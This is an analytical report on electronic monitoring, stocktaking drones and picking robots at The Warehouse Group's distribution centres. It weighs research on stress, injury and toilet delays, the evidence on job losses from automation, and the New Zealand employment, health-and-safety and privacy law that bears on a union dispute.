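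Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the reason workers were given for the monitoring. Some employers used it to hold individuals to account for their performance, often with rewards or punishments, while others used it for administration or safety, such as documenting how people do a job. The correlation with stress was almost the same for both, at 0.15 for performance and 0.16 for administration or safety, although the latter figure comes from four samples and is too imprecise to rule out zero. Attitudes to work differed more clearly. They were worse under monitoring for performance, with a correlation of −0.20, and very slightly better under monitoring for administration or safety.

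This suggests that measurement may be stressful whatever its purpose, and that workers resent it more when it can be used against them. But the performance category includes both bonuses and reprimands, so the effect of reprimands cannot be separated from that of bonuses.

Siegel and colleagues found a stronger negative correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction when workers had a performance target (−0.25) than when they did not (−0.08). Targets made no clear difference to the correlation with stress, but feedback did. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system told workers how they were doing, and none when it did not. The headsets at Foodstuffs give this kind of feedback many times a shift by announcing the time taken after each job. These comparisons are between separate groups of studies, which may have differed in other ways, such as how many took place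 in real workplaces.

### Surveys of algorithmic management

The best recent sample comes from a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. The interviewers chose people at random, so aggrieved workers could not skew the sample by volunteering. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, August 2026) used the survey to examine digital monitoring, automatic task allocation and performance ratings by third parties. Only monitoring was associated with all five health problems in the analysis: stress, depression or anxiety; muscle and joint pain; headaches or eyestrain; fatigue; and accidents or injuries.

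Monitored workers had slightly higher odds of reporting each problem, by 9% to 14%. For stress, depression or anxiety, the odds were 11% higher, so if 28 in 100 unmonitored workers reported it, about 30 in 100 similar monitored workers would. Ordinary problems at work, such as time pressure, bullying or a lack of autonomy, made a much larger difference. Each additional one raised the odds of stress, depression or anxiety by 85%.

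The researchers adjusted for those problems when they calculated the effect of monitoring. This makes it less likely that the effect is simply due to monitored workers having worse jobs. But the adjustment may also hide some of the harm, because monitoring can itself create time pressure and reduce autonomy.

A Swedish survey of 978 drivers and warehouse workers, about three-quarters of them union members, is closer to The Warehouse Group's situation. In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) scored each person on 11 questions about how far software assigned, monitored and judged their work. Workers with high scores were 2.1 times as likely as those with low scores to report severe psychological distress, and 1.9 times as likely to have had a work accident in the past year that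 required sick leave.

Among the 378 warehouse workers, distress and accidents were still clearly linked to algorithmic management, but pain, headaches and poor sleep were not. The high-scoring group had only 84 people, including drivers, so these estimates are imprecise. The researchers recruited mainly through social media, which may have attracted people with complaints. But their scale put workers who experienced only surveillance in the low group. This would include a picker whose software only timed scans, so the survey could have missed harm from monitoring alone.

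Because such surveys are taken at a single point in time, they cannot prove that the software made anyone ill. Workers who are already distressed may notice monitoring more, or struggle to meet a target that others find easy. Nilsson and colleagues consider this kind of reverse effect less likely for accidents, which are separate events rather than continuing conditions.

Using a new survey covering all 27 European Union countries, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that algorithmic management was associated with more stress and less ability to take breaks. Software that dictated how to do tasks, or how fast, was most strongly linked to intense work and a lack of discretion. A warehouse management system that gives a picker one task after another partly dictates the method or pace of work, even if nobody looks at the scan times.

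### Pace and injury in American warehouses

*Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023), the most detailed survey of warehouse workers, covered 1,484 Amazon workers at 451 sites in the United States. Of those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53% had been injured at Amazon, compared with 26% of those who never felt it. The corresponding figures for burnout were 78% and 15%. Of the workers who could not take breaks when they needed to, 47% had been injured, compared with 36% of those who could.

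Pressure could cause injuries by making people lift carelessly or skip the rest that strained muscles need. But an injured worker may also feel more pressure because the same rate has become harder to reach. Either explanation, or both, could account for the survey's results.

The survey may also exaggerate how common injuries are. Gutelius and Pinto recruited workers through Facebook advertisements and offered entry into a prize draw. Nearly 32% of those who had been at Amazon for a year or less reported an injury, while the company's official figure for 2022 was 6.7 per 100 workers. Gutelius and Pinto attribute part of the gap to injuries that are never officially recorded. Injured workers were probably also keener to answer. Still, 64% of respondents said that workers' safety was a high priority at Amazon, so they were not uniformly hostile to the company.

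Official records avoid this problem, though they miss unreported injuries. Gutelius and Pinto describe a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran that used such records to compare Amazon sites with more and fewer robots. Sites with more robots had fewer sudden injuries but more injuries of other kinds, and sprains and strains rose in busy periods such as the Prime Day sale. Burtch and colleagues attributed this to faster and less varied work. The Warehouse Group's goods-to-person automation could involve a similar trade-off, since a picker at a fixed station walks less but may repeat the same movements all shift.

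In 2021, safety inspectors in Washington State alleged that Amazon's monitoring and discipline had a "direct connection" to disorders of the muscles and joints, in a citation quoted by Gutelius and Pinto. This is the American evidence closest to the union's concern about discipline. But a citation is an accusation that the employer can contest, and it includes no estimate of how many injuries discipline adds.

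### What delaying the toilet does to workers

In the same Amazon survey, 23% of workers said their production rate always or most of the time made it hard to take time to use the toilet, and another 31% said it sometimes did. *At Work and Under Watch*, Khan's report for the charity Oxfam, also covers 444 Walmart warehouse workers, among whom the figures were 24% and 33%. The problem is therefore not limited to Amazon, and Walmart, like The Warehouse, is a general retailer. But the question was about the production rate, not about supervisors following or reprimanding workers.

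An Amazon worker in Massachusetts told researchers that work piled up during a toilet visit, so the worker had to catch up for the rest of the shift. This can make people put off going to the toilet even if no manager ever mentions their breaks. To solve the problem, an employer would need to provide cover or adjust the workload, as well as stop any reprimands.

Khan lists urinary tract infections, incontinence, and bladder, bowel and kidney conditions among the possible consequences of delaying going to the toilet. Holding urine makes infection more likely because bacteria have longer to multiply in the bladder. Ignoring the urge to empty the bowel can cause constipation because the body keeps drawing water out of the stool. Some workers drink less to avoid needing the toilet, which risks dehydration in a job that involves hours of walking and lifting. The risk comes mainly from waiting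 habitually, since an occasional wait does a healthy adult no lasting harm.

The risks are greater for pregnant, older and ill workers. In pregnancy the womb presses on the bladder, so women need to urinate more often, and an untreated urinary infection can spread to the kidneys or bring on early labour. Older men often have an enlarged prostate, which makes them urinate more slowly and more often. Diabetes and some blood pressure medicines make people produce more urine, and people with inflammatory bowel disease may have only a few minutes' warning. These conditions could matter at The Warehouse Group because some of its workers are probably middle-aged or older. Courtney says some have worked there for 15 to 30 years.

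A uniform rule about gaps in scanning disadvantages these workers. In the earlier worked example, a picker whose employer counted gaps as time worked scored 97.3% on a shift with two toilet visits. With five visits of the same length, she would score 93.3%. To explain the lower score, she might have to tell a supervisor about a pregnancy or illness she would rather keep private.

### What employers gain from the records

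Employers also want things from monitoring that meta-analyses of individual performance don't measure. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists better resource planning and greater safety, as well as productivity, among the possible benefits. A distribution centre that knows how long picking takes can work out how many people it needs before a sale, which could spare workers a frantic shift. But this requires only average times, not an explanation of a gap in one person's work.

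Scan records can also make comparisons between workers fairer, because they cover everyone, while a supervisor may favour friends or notice only the people nearby. The comparisons can still mislead if one picker gets heavier goods or more crowded aisles. Scan records can also show who needs training. In the Amazon survey, 36% of workers thought the company used electronic monitoring mainly to develop their skills, while 45% thought it was mainly for control or discipline.

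Managers tend to be satisfied with such tools. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD survey of employers, found that managers often thought the tools improved their decisions. But some worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that the software's logic was hard to follow and that the software did not adequately protect workers' health. These managers had reason to defend systems their firms had bought, which makes their doubts about health somewhat more credible.

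There is less evidence that monitoring makes workers safer. It could reveal a dangerous aisle or a worker who has stopped moving after a fall, but the meta-analyses measured stress, attitudes and performance, not whether monitoring prevented accidents. Parker's safety argument for The Warehouse Group is about drones that replace work at height, so it does not depend on timing pickers.

### From Amazon to a unionised site in New Zealand

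Amazon monitors its workers more closely than most warehouses do. Gutelius and Pinto report that 77% of its workers said technology could detect, always or most of the time, whether they were actively working, compared with 47% in a survey of American warehouse workers generally. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* covers firms in six countries, not including New Zealand, and reports that tools for evaluating workers were highly prevalent only in the United States.

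Institutions may explain some of the differences between countries. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found that digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with worse jobs almost exclusively in central and eastern Europe. Results in western Europe were generally neutral, which the paper attributes to labour market institutions such as those that set pay and conditions. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, cites Nordic evidence in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the harm is smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. TUAC has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the European pattern.

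A union does not guarantee that influence. A survey of Danish union members by FEPS, a centre-left think tank, linked algorithmic management to heavier workloads, more stress and less trust in employers, and found that the practice was already widespread in warehouses. Members with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the survey cannot reliably show how many workers are affected. The Swedish study also found distress and accidents in a largely unionised workforce, but did not compare members with non-members working under the same software.

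The American percentages are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many of The Warehouse Group's workers delay going to the toilet. Pickers in Auckland or Christchurch could still delay for the same reasons if they have tight targets and nobody covers for them. Workers First Union can negotiate over targets and cover, while most Amazon workers in the United States have no union to do this. But Courtney said she had already spent eight months on the toilet complaint when her members protested.

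## Drones, the picking robot and the fear of job losses

The Warehouse Group's stocktaking drones take over routine counting at the racks, and its goods-to-person automation removes much of the walking from picking. Either can reduce the number of people a distribution centre needs. There is no public evidence that either has led to a redundancy yet, but the company plans to cut its supply chain costs further, and the union's members are worried mainly about future job losses.

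### How a stocktaking drone works

A stocktaking drone takes off from a charging station and flies along an aisle, one rack level at a time. Its camera photographs each storage place or reads the barcode on the pallet. Satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, so the drone navigates using cameras and other sensors, or markers on the racks. Software compares the images or barcodes with the stock record in the warehouse management system. If the record shows a pallet where the drone found an empty space, the software lists a mismatch and a person goes to check.

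Companies often fly the drones when nobody is working in the aisles. Ingka Group's *One hundred drones now used across IKEA retail for stock inventory* describes a fleet that counts stock in Ikea stores outside operating hours. In the United States, the drinks distributor Southern Glazer's has more than 40 drones at nine sites. ChannelLife US reports that such drones interest warehouse operators who want a better view of their stock "without adding headcount". An employer with that aim will hire fewer stock counters, even if it never dismisses one.

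Most figures for the labour that drones save come from companies that sell or have bought them. *Walmart Has Found a Great Way to Use Drones* (Wahba, 2016) covered Walmart's plan to use drones in its warehouses. The retailer said at the time that drones could check in about a day what took employees a month. This forecast of checking time does not show how many fewer people a warehouse would employ.

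A drone generally sees only the front of the rack. It cannot open a carton to count the loose items inside or find out why a pallet is missing. The Warehouse Group's advertisement for an *AM Inventory Distribution Centre Team Member*, a job in its stocktaking team, lists regular counts of part of the stock, which drones could largely take over. But the worker would also investigate discrepancies, sort out problem stock, check that outgoing pallets were sound and correctly labelled, and train colleagues. Drones might increase the investigative work for a while, because more frequent counts turn up more errors.

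### Whether the drones end work at height

Parker argues that the drones improve safety because people no longer need to work at height in machinery every night. Falls from warehouse racks are rare but can kill, and people who work at night are more likely to be tired. Keeping people on the ground is also more reliable than giving them a harness, which protects them only when they use it properly.

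The drones probably don't end work at height altogether. When a drone reports a mismatch on an upper level, somebody still has to go up to look or bring the pallet down. The job advertisement also requires the worker to use a stock picker at height, which is a machine that lifts its operator up to the racks. The advertisement is undated, though it was online by April 2026, and it may describe the job as it was before the drones. Even if the company posted it after the drones arrived, Parker could still be right about the nights, because the advertised shift runs from 6am to 2.30pm.

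The company has not published injury figures from before and after it introduced the drones, so outsiders cannot measure the safety benefit. Even so, fewer hours at height must mean fewer chances to fall, which is a good reason to use drones. The company could keep them and still guarantee the stock counters other work, so safety does not justify refusing that guarantee. The terms of redeployment would also matter, because a move to days could cut the counters' pay if they earned extra for working nights.

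### How goods-to-person automation changes picking

Walking takes up about half of an order picker's time and searching another fifth, according to a common estimate in *Facilities Planning*, a textbook by Tompkins and colleagues. Goods-to-person automation removes most of this walking and searching. One widely used design stores small goods in bins stacked in a dense grid. Robots on top of the grid lift out the right bin and deliver it to a fixed station, where a screen shows the worker how many items to take. Other designs use shuttles that run on rails between shelves, or mobile robots that carry whole shelving units.

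By the textbook's figures, ten hours of conventional picking would fall to three if the machine removed all the walking and searching. In practice the saving would be smaller, because workers sometimes wait for a bin and somebody has to fill the bins. The machine also handles only goods that fit in it, which would exclude much of The Warehouse's furniture and other bulky stock.

People still unload the containers, fill the bins, take out the items, pack the bulky goods and load the trucks. Robot arms can already do some of the grasping at the station, so even that task may not always need people. Manual and automated picking can also coexist. *Wurth Australia taps Dematic for two-site automation* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes plans by a distributor of more than 22,000 products to install automated storage alongside manual picking zones. Orders will move between the two before machinery seals,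 labels and sorts the cartons.

Jobs are at greater risk when a company uses automation to merge sites. In South Auckland, the workwear and safety supplier NZ Safety Blackwoods replaced five distribution centres with one automated centre, according to DEMM's *NZ Safety Blackwoods opens national distribution centre with AutoStore system*. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company designed the building to reduce manual handling and keep workers away from moving machinery. Such a centre may be safer for its workers, but people at a closed site keep their jobs only if they can travel or move to the new one.

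In 2020 the Australian supermarket group Woolworths announced two new distribution centres in Sydney, at least one of them automated, at a cost of more than A$700 million. It expected to employ about 650 people there and to cut about 1,350 jobs at three older sites. The Warehouse Group has announced no such plan.

### What The Warehouse Group has bought and planned

It is unclear exactly what the company has installed. Courtney said the large robot in Auckland would pack small items, Tilo calls it a stock-picking robot, and Parker refers to goods-to-person automation. All three are probably describing the same equipment. A storage grid would fit these descriptions, but so would several other designs. No supplier for the robot or the drones appears in Parker's statement or the company's recent announcements to investors.

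In October 2025, more than a year before the protest, The Warehouse Group (2025) told investors that future investment would include "new automation in our distribution centre to improve our efficiencies". At the shareholders' meeting the following month, chief executive Mark Stirton said the company would cut costs immediately while investing in areas such as its supply chain. The Warehouse Group's *2025 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2025) also records that he had given the head of supply chain a seat on the leadership team.

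The Warehouse Group's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) explains why managers were looking at distribution. Distribution costs rose 5.5% in the half-year to 1 February 2026, while sales rose only 0.3%. The company called the flow of goods into The Warehouse "costly and inefficient" and was reviewing the supply chain to reduce the cost of serving customers. It spent NZ$1.1 million on supply chain projects in those six months and nothing in the same period a year earlier.

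These are small sums for warehouse automation. The group's capital spending for the year to August 2026 was NZ$21.1 million, most of it on stores, according to the results announcement in ShareChat's *WHS*. This suggests the company has automated part of its distribution work rather than rebuilt a whole centre. But capital spending can understate the extent of automation, because a company can rent drones and robots or pay for them over several years.

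On 2 November 2026, ten days before the protest, the company released a new strategy. The announcement, in ShareChat's *WHS*, promised a simpler and "lower-cost integrated supply chain" as one of the ways to raise profits. It did not mention job cuts, and cheaper freight, fewer markdowns and better forecasts could all lower supply chain costs without affecting pickers. Still, workers who read the announcement during bargaining had reason to wonder how much of the saving would come from labour.

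### Whether both sides can be right about jobs

Parker says no roles have been lost to the drones, while Courtney says the stocktaking team is smaller. Both could be true. Suppose a distribution centre has 12 permanent stock counters and 60 permanent pickers. After drones arrive, three counters move to picking and two others resign without being replaced, which leaves seven permanent counters. The company then hires three temporary workers for a busy period.

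| | Before the drones | After the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stock counters | 12 | 7 |
| Permanent pickers | 60 | 63 |
| Temporary workers | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone at the site | 72 | 73 |

The stocktaking team has shrunk by five, but nobody has been made redundant, and the site employs one more person than before. It also has two fewer permanent jobs. A union would count those two jobs as lost because nobody can apply for them any more, while a manager might say no roles were lost because nobody had to leave.

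Parker's assurance about the drones is therefore stronger than his assurance about the goods-to-person automation. According to Tilo's paraphrase, Parker said that no roles had been lost because of the drones, but only that no permanent positions had been made redundant because of the automation. The second assurance would still be true if the company had left vacancies unfilled, let temporary contracts run out or ended labour-hire placements. The company could settle the matter by publishing the number of permanent and temporary workers in each team before and after the machines arrived.

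The public records mildly favour Parker. The interim results show that the company spent more on distribution centre labour in the half-year to February 2026 than a year earlier. But the increase could reflect higher wages or overtime rather than more staff, and the period may have ended before the robot was doing much work.

The job advertisement also shows that the company was still recruiting for its stocktaking team at some point, at NZ$30.28 an hour. It lists the contract as permanent, but the text below describes the job as a "fixed term opportunity" for the peak season. If the text is correct, the company was filling a gap in the team with temporary labour. This would fit both Courtney's account of a shrinking permanent team and Parker's account of extra temporary roles.

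Redeployment also becomes harder as automation spreads. A company that has only bought drones can move its stock counters into picking, but once a robot reduces the need for pickers as well, there are fewer jobs to move them to.

### The head office cuts

The company's largest recent job cuts were at its head office and were unrelated to warehouse machinery. In February 2026, The Warehouse Group (2026) confirmed that it would cut about 270 roles. It was handing parts of its technology, accounting, call centre and payroll work to Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT and outsourcing company. Stirton said the existing costs were "not sustainable for a value retailer".

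The company expected to pay about NZ$6 million in redundancy costs, or roughly NZ$22,000 per role. It expected annual labour savings to reach about NZ$17 million by the 2031 financial year. Redundancy pay is unlikely to deter an employer from cutting jobs when the savings are that large, which helps explain why a union might prefer a redeployment clause to a larger payout.

The arrangement was much narrower at first. In September 2025, The Warehouse Group's *TWG partners with Tata Consultancy Services* (2025) presented the partnership as a way to save on software licences and outsourced IT services. It said the deal would free the company's own technology teams "to focus on what matters most". Less than five months later, the company confirmed that it was moving parts of technology, among other functions, to Tata. The September announcement had not promised to protect jobs, but the workers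 in Auckland and Christchurch had just seen a modest efficiency project grow into a large restructure.

The company's outsourcing of office work is weak evidence that it will cut pickers' jobs. It cannot move the unloading of a container in Auckland to an office in India. In the half-year to February, head office labour costs fell by 9.6% while spending on labour in stores and distribution centres rose. The company seems to have deliberately made its first cuts among staff who do not handle goods.

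The Warehouse Group's staff surveys give little information about how distribution centre workers feel. Shareholders heard in November 2025 that the company's employee score had doubled to 36. The score measures how many more employees would recommend the company as a place to work than would not. According to a note in the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), it did not survey distribution centre workers that year. The year before, the score was 19.6 with them and 18.2 without them, so they were then more likely to recommend the company than their colleagues were. It is unclear whether this was still true when the drones and the robot arrived.

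### What happens to workers when firms automate

Firms that buy robots often end up employing more people. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers and found that those that adopted robots increased employment by about 10% on average, while the others lost jobs. Automation can lower a firm's costs, which helps it sell more, and it then needs more workers in other parts of the business.

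Some of these gains come at the expense of competitors. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo's *Competing with Robots* (2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots also grew, but their rivals shrank enough to reduce employment in the industry overall. Firms that are already doing well may also be more likely to buy robots, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are.

The Warehouse Group has less room to grow than a manufacturer that can export. The number of items it sold rose by 1.5% in the half-year to February, excluding the effect of store openings and closures. It had 217 stores in February and hopes to open four or five a year, which would add about 2% annually. If the volume of goods grew by 2% a year and automation cut the labour needed per item by a tenth, growth would take more than five years to restore the lost work. If automation halved the labour per item,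 growth would take about 35 years to do so.

A firm's total employment can also rise while some of its existing workers lose jobs or earnings. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) used Dutch records from 2000 to 2016 to compare workers whose employers had just made a large investment in automation with similar workers whose employers did so later. After the investment, existing workers were more likely to leave the firm and spent more days out of work. Over five years they lost, on average, roughly a tenth of one year's earnings. Most of this loss came from time without work, as hourly or daily pay hardly changed.

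At the advertised rate for the stocktaking job, 40 paid hours a week come to about NZ$63,000 a year, and a tenth of that is NZ$6,300. The one-tenth figure is an average that includes the many workers who lost nothing, so those who lost their jobs did far worse. Older workers and those with long service bore a disproportionate share of the losses, and benefits replaced only part of the lost income. Bessen and colleagues also found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and did so gradually.

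The Dutch study is probably the best guide to the risk in Auckland because it covers firms outside manufacturing and follows individual workers. It supports Courtney's concern for long-serving members more than a fear of sudden mass dismissal. But it covers every kind of automation, including office software, and Dutch employment law and benefits differ from New Zealand's, so a picking robot in one warehouse could have a larger or smaller effect.

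### Looking for work in New Zealand

Unemployment was 5.4% in December 2025, a ten-year high, according to the interim results. Courtney called the November 2026 rate an 11-year high, which implies that it was at least 5.4%. Economic growth was also weak at the end of 2025, at 0.2% a year.

Hyslop and Townsend (2017) found in *The Longer Term Impacts of Job Displacement on Labour Market Outcomes* that workers who lost their jobs in New Zealand were less likely to be employed, and earned less, for years afterwards. Someone who has spent 25 years at one distribution centre may also have little recent experience of applying for jobs. Other warehouses are the obvious places to look for work, but some of them are installing the same kinds of machines.

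A weak job market also makes it harder for the company to keep avoiding redundancies, because fewer people resign when other jobs are scarce. If 10% of a workforce of 300 resign in a year, the employer can remove 30 jobs by not replacing them. If only 5% resign, it can remove 15 jobs this way, and to remove 30 it must find other work for another 15 people or make them redundant.

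## What New Zealand law requires of the employer

New Zealand law lets The Warehouse Group time its workers' scans and replace workers with machines, but the company must consult people before it decides to cut their jobs, give them access to toilets, and collect information about them fairly. The rules on consultation and rest breaks are fairly clear. But there appears to be no published ruling on a warehouse worker disciplined for a gap in scanning, so the toilet complaint would depend on general principles.

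### Losing a job to a machine

The *Employment Relations Act 2000* requires employers to act in good faith. Before making a decision that is likely to end people's jobs, an employer must give them the relevant information and a chance to comment on it. If it had good reason, The Warehouse Group could keep details such as the price it negotiated for a robot confidential, but it could not withhold other information just because it was in the same document.

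This duty may arise too late to affect the choice of technology, since a company can buy a robot long before it proposes any redundancies. It may never arise if the company shrinks a team by moving people and leaving vacancies unfilled. The Act's duty of good faith also covers consultation about how changes to the business will affect employees, but it does not give them or their union a veto.

The Act requires every collective agreement to include a clause protecting employees in a restructuring, but it defines restructuring as contracting work out or selling all or part of the business. The clause must set out how the employer will negotiate with the new employer, including over whether staff can transfer. The company's transfer of head office work to Tata Consultancy Services would ordinarily count as contracting out. Introducing picking robots would not count as restructuring, because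 there is no new employer to negotiate with. The union therefore has to win the protection Courtney wants against automation through bargaining.

A worker who loses a job to automation can bring a personal grievance, a formal claim against the employer. According to the Employers' & Manufacturers' Association's guide for employers, *Employment Relations Act 2000* (2025), this is the only way to challenge a dismissal. The Employment Relations Authority, the tribunal that usually hears such claims first, considers whether a fair and reasonable employer could have acted as this one did. In a redundancy, the employer must have a genuine business reason and follow a fair process. Saving labour costs can be a genuine reason even if the company is profitable, but the Authority can check whether the company's figures support its explanation.

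A fair employer is also expected to consider redeployment. If the company dismissed a picker with 25 years' service while advertising a stocktaking job she could do, it would struggle to defend the dismissal. But the law does not guarantee her another job, and Parker's promise to redeploy people in line with the company's obligations may add little to those obligations.

New Zealand law does not require an employer to give redundancy pay unless the worker's employment agreement provides for it, so the union has to negotiate this as well.

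The *Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026*, in force since 21 February 2026, makes some dismissals harder to challenge. The Employment Relations Authority can no longer find a dismissal unjustified solely because of procedural mistakes that did not cause unfair treatment. A manager who listened properly but sent a letter a day late would now be safer, while one who consulted only after making the decision would still be at risk.

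The amendments also prevent most employees who earn NZ$200,000 or more from challenging a dismissal, though this will not affect a stock counter on about NZ$63,000. A more relevant change affects new employees, who used to start on the terms of the collective agreement for their first 30 days even if they had not joined the union. Now the employer only has to tell them about the agreement and the union, and give them a copy of the agreement. So a redeployment clause would not automatically protect new pickers who stayed out of the union.

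### When the workers may strike

Workers can lawfully strike for a redeployment clause while their union is negotiating a collective agreement. Under the Employment Relations Act, they must wait at least 40 days after bargaining begins, and any previous agreement that covered them must have expired, even if its terms still apply. The union must also win a secret ballot of the members who would strike and give the employer written notice.

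A strike is unlawful if it relates to a personal grievance or a disagreement over what an existing agreement means. Striking over one worker's reprimand would therefore be legally risky, while striking for a new clause on job security or monitoring would be an ordinary bargaining strike. This may be one reason the union presented its action as a fight for job security, although its members also had plenty of reasons to worry about their jobs.

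Workers may also strike without a ballot if they have reasonable grounds to believe health or safety justifies it. If someone challenged such a strike in court, the workers would have to prove it was lawful. Courtney's account of her colleagues' accidents might support such a strike, but she would need evidence that the monitoring caused the accidents.

The strike notice must state where the strike will take place and when it will begin and end. If the union gave notice for 12 November, the notice would show how long the union intended the strike to last.

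An employer may suspend striking workers without pay until the strike ends. Since July 2025 it may also deduct pay for a partial strike, in which workers keep doing some of their work. For example, pickers who collected orders but refused to use their scanning devices could lose a calculated share of their wages or a flat 10%.

### Rest breaks and access to toilets

A worker on the 6am to 2.30pm shift that the company advertised for a stocktaking job is entitled to two paid 10-minute rest breaks and a 30-minute meal break. Unless the worker and the employer agree on other times, the employer must space the breaks evenly as far as is reasonable and practicable. That would put them at about 8am, 10.15am and 12.30pm. An agreement cannot remove these breaks, and an employer that fails to provide them is liable to a penalty.

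These rules do not mention toilets. Before May 2019, the law required breaks that gave employees a reasonable opportunity for "rest, refreshment and attention to personal matters", according to the Labour Inspectorate's *Position statement* (2017). Parliament then went back to breaks of a fixed number and length. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *New Zealand Tramways & Public Passenger Transport Employees' Union Wellington Branch Inc* (2025), a judgment about bus drivers' shifts, quotes the minister as saying that the change would give employees enough time to "rest, refresh, and eat".

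Workers may need the toilet outside their breaks, even if an employer argues that they should wait. The breaks are minimums, and some people cannot wait two hours. A worker who has to spend most of a 10-minute break walking to the toilet and back also gets little rest.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 is more useful to the union. It requires a business to protect its workers' physical and mental health as far as is reasonably practicable. This includes giving workers access to adequate facilities, and regulations under the Act specifically cover toilets. Providing a clean toilet would not be enough if workers reasonably believed they would be punished for using it.

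What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the business knows about it, and what the business could do to prevent it. An employer can also rely on the cost of prevention, but only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Telling supervisors not to question ordinary toilet visits would cost almost nothing. If Courtney told the company in March that people were delaying visits, the company would also struggle to say it did not know about the risk.

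The Act also requires the business to involve workers in decisions about facilities and about changes that may affect their health. Trained health and safety representatives can issue a notice requiring the business to fix a breach, and at a distribution centre they could do this before the bargaining finishes. In 2025 the government announced plans to let small, low-risk firms concentrate on critical risks and basic facilities, but The Warehouse Group is too large to qualify.

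Safety law can also encourage monitoring. WorkSafe, the health and safety regulator, accepted AI camera monitoring at Ecostore, a maker of household and body-care products, as part of a safety undertaking. These undertakings are binding promises a business makes to improve safety, usually instead of facing prosecution. The decision drew criticism. Cameras that spot someone reaching into a machine could prevent an injury, but they also record people working safely, and managers may later want the images for other purposes.

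The Ecostore decision shows that WorkSafe accepts that AI monitoring can be compatible with workers' health. It does not settle whether monitoring complies with privacy law, which a different regulator oversees. It would also be a poor precedent for timing pickers, because a gap in scanning indicates lost output much more often than danger.

### What privacy law allows an employer to record

The Privacy Act 2020 has 13 principles for handling personal information, which is information about an identifiable person, such as scan times linked to a worker's login. Employers may collect only what they need for a lawful purpose, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *What information is my employer entitled to collect while I'm working?* (2025) adds that they may not collect information "just because they can". Employers must also tell workers what they are collecting and why.

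The law firm Lane Neave, in *Workplace privacy in the digital age*, says that monitoring is not unlawful in itself but must be reasonable, proportionate and transparent. An employer must not collect information unfairly or intrude unreasonably on someone's personal affairs. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, whether an employer has done so depends on the purpose, the degree of intrusion, and the time and place.

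A complaint about recording at work shows where the limits might lie. *Case note 289943* (2018), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, describes a delivery worker who discovered that cameras on his New Zealand Post vehicle were recording his phone calls and conversations. The company said it needed the sound to investigate accidents. The Commissioner was not convinced, because the company had collected thousands of hours of recordings and there had been relatively few accidents. The company also had not told the worker it was recording sound. It reached a settlement with him and stopped using cameras that recorded sound on these vehicles.

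In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Case note 32277* (2003), an employer hid a camera in a locker room to catch a thief. The Commissioner allowed this, partly because movement near one locker triggered the camera and the employer stopped using it after identifying the thief. The camera also did not capture the showers or toilets.

Timing scans is less intrusive than recording conversations, and a warehouse needs the scans to keep track of its stock. But scanning continues all shift, like New Zealand Post's sound recording, and covers everyone whether or not anything is wrong. The Commissioner would probably accept the scans and look more closely at the reports a company makes from them. A list of every two-minute pause would be harder to justify than a total for the shift.

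The Act applies whether or not the company's system is AI, so the company's insistence that it is not makes little difference. *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's 2023 guidance, defines AI much more broadly than the OECD does. Its definition includes software that turns noisy data into standard outputs, which could cover a drone that reads photographs of racks. It also includes automation of tasks that people did "until recently", so a system that flags gaps might count if supervisors used to look for them themselves.

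The Commissioner expects an employer to assess such a tool's effect on privacy before using it, explain the tool to the people affected, and have a person review its output before acting on it. The guidance warns that people who oversee automated systems often miss mistakes. A supervisor who only read out a list of gaps and demanded explanations would be doing little to review the output. These are the regulator's expectations rather than separate legal duties, but an employer that ignored them would find it harder to show it had complied with the principles.

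### Staffing forecasts, discipline and following workers

If the company uses gap times only to predict how many people it needs on each shift, its purpose is lawful and averages would be enough. The University of Waikato's *A quick tour of the privacy principles* (2020), a copy of an official summary, says that organisations should not require identifying information unless they need it, so the company should remove the names before making the forecast. Under the *Privacy Act 2020*, an organisation need not notify people about information it will not use in a form that identifies them. The company would still have to explain the scanning itself, because the system uses each worker's identity to assign tasks. If it does, using gap times for forecasts is almost certainly lawful.

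Using the same gap times to discipline a worker is much riskier. An employer can generally use personal information only for the purpose it collected it for, or a directly related one. If the company told workers that it recorded scans to manage stock and plan staffing, it would struggle to justify a warning based on them. If it told workers that it monitored individual efficiency, as Parker's statement may suggest, it would have a better case. The answer probably depends on the company's monitoring policy, which is unpublished.

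The company would also have to take reasonable steps to check that the information was accurate and not misleading. The record alone is not enough, because a gap can have many causes. Before giving a warning, a fair employer would tell the worker what the concern was, listen to her explanation and genuinely consider it. A worker could bring a grievance over an unfair warning even if she kept her job. If she needed the toilet more often because of pregnancy or a disability, the warning could also be unlawful discrimination.

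Employers can sometimes use electronic records to discipline workers. Mondaq's *Workplace surveillance a legitimate tool* describes *Stuart v Downer New Zealand Ltd*, in which the company dismissed a street cleaner for falsifying his timesheets after comparing them with his truck's GPS records. A worker who claimed to be picking while sitting in her car would be in a similar position, but a worker who went to the toilet would not, because she would not have lied about anything.

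Misusing personal information can also damage an employer's case. *Privacy issues in employment*, a law firm's paper, describes a disciplinary process that Fire and Emergency New Zealand began after looking into an employee's account for station meals. The Employment Relations Authority thought the organisation had breached five privacy principles, partly by collecting information in an unreasonably intrusive way.

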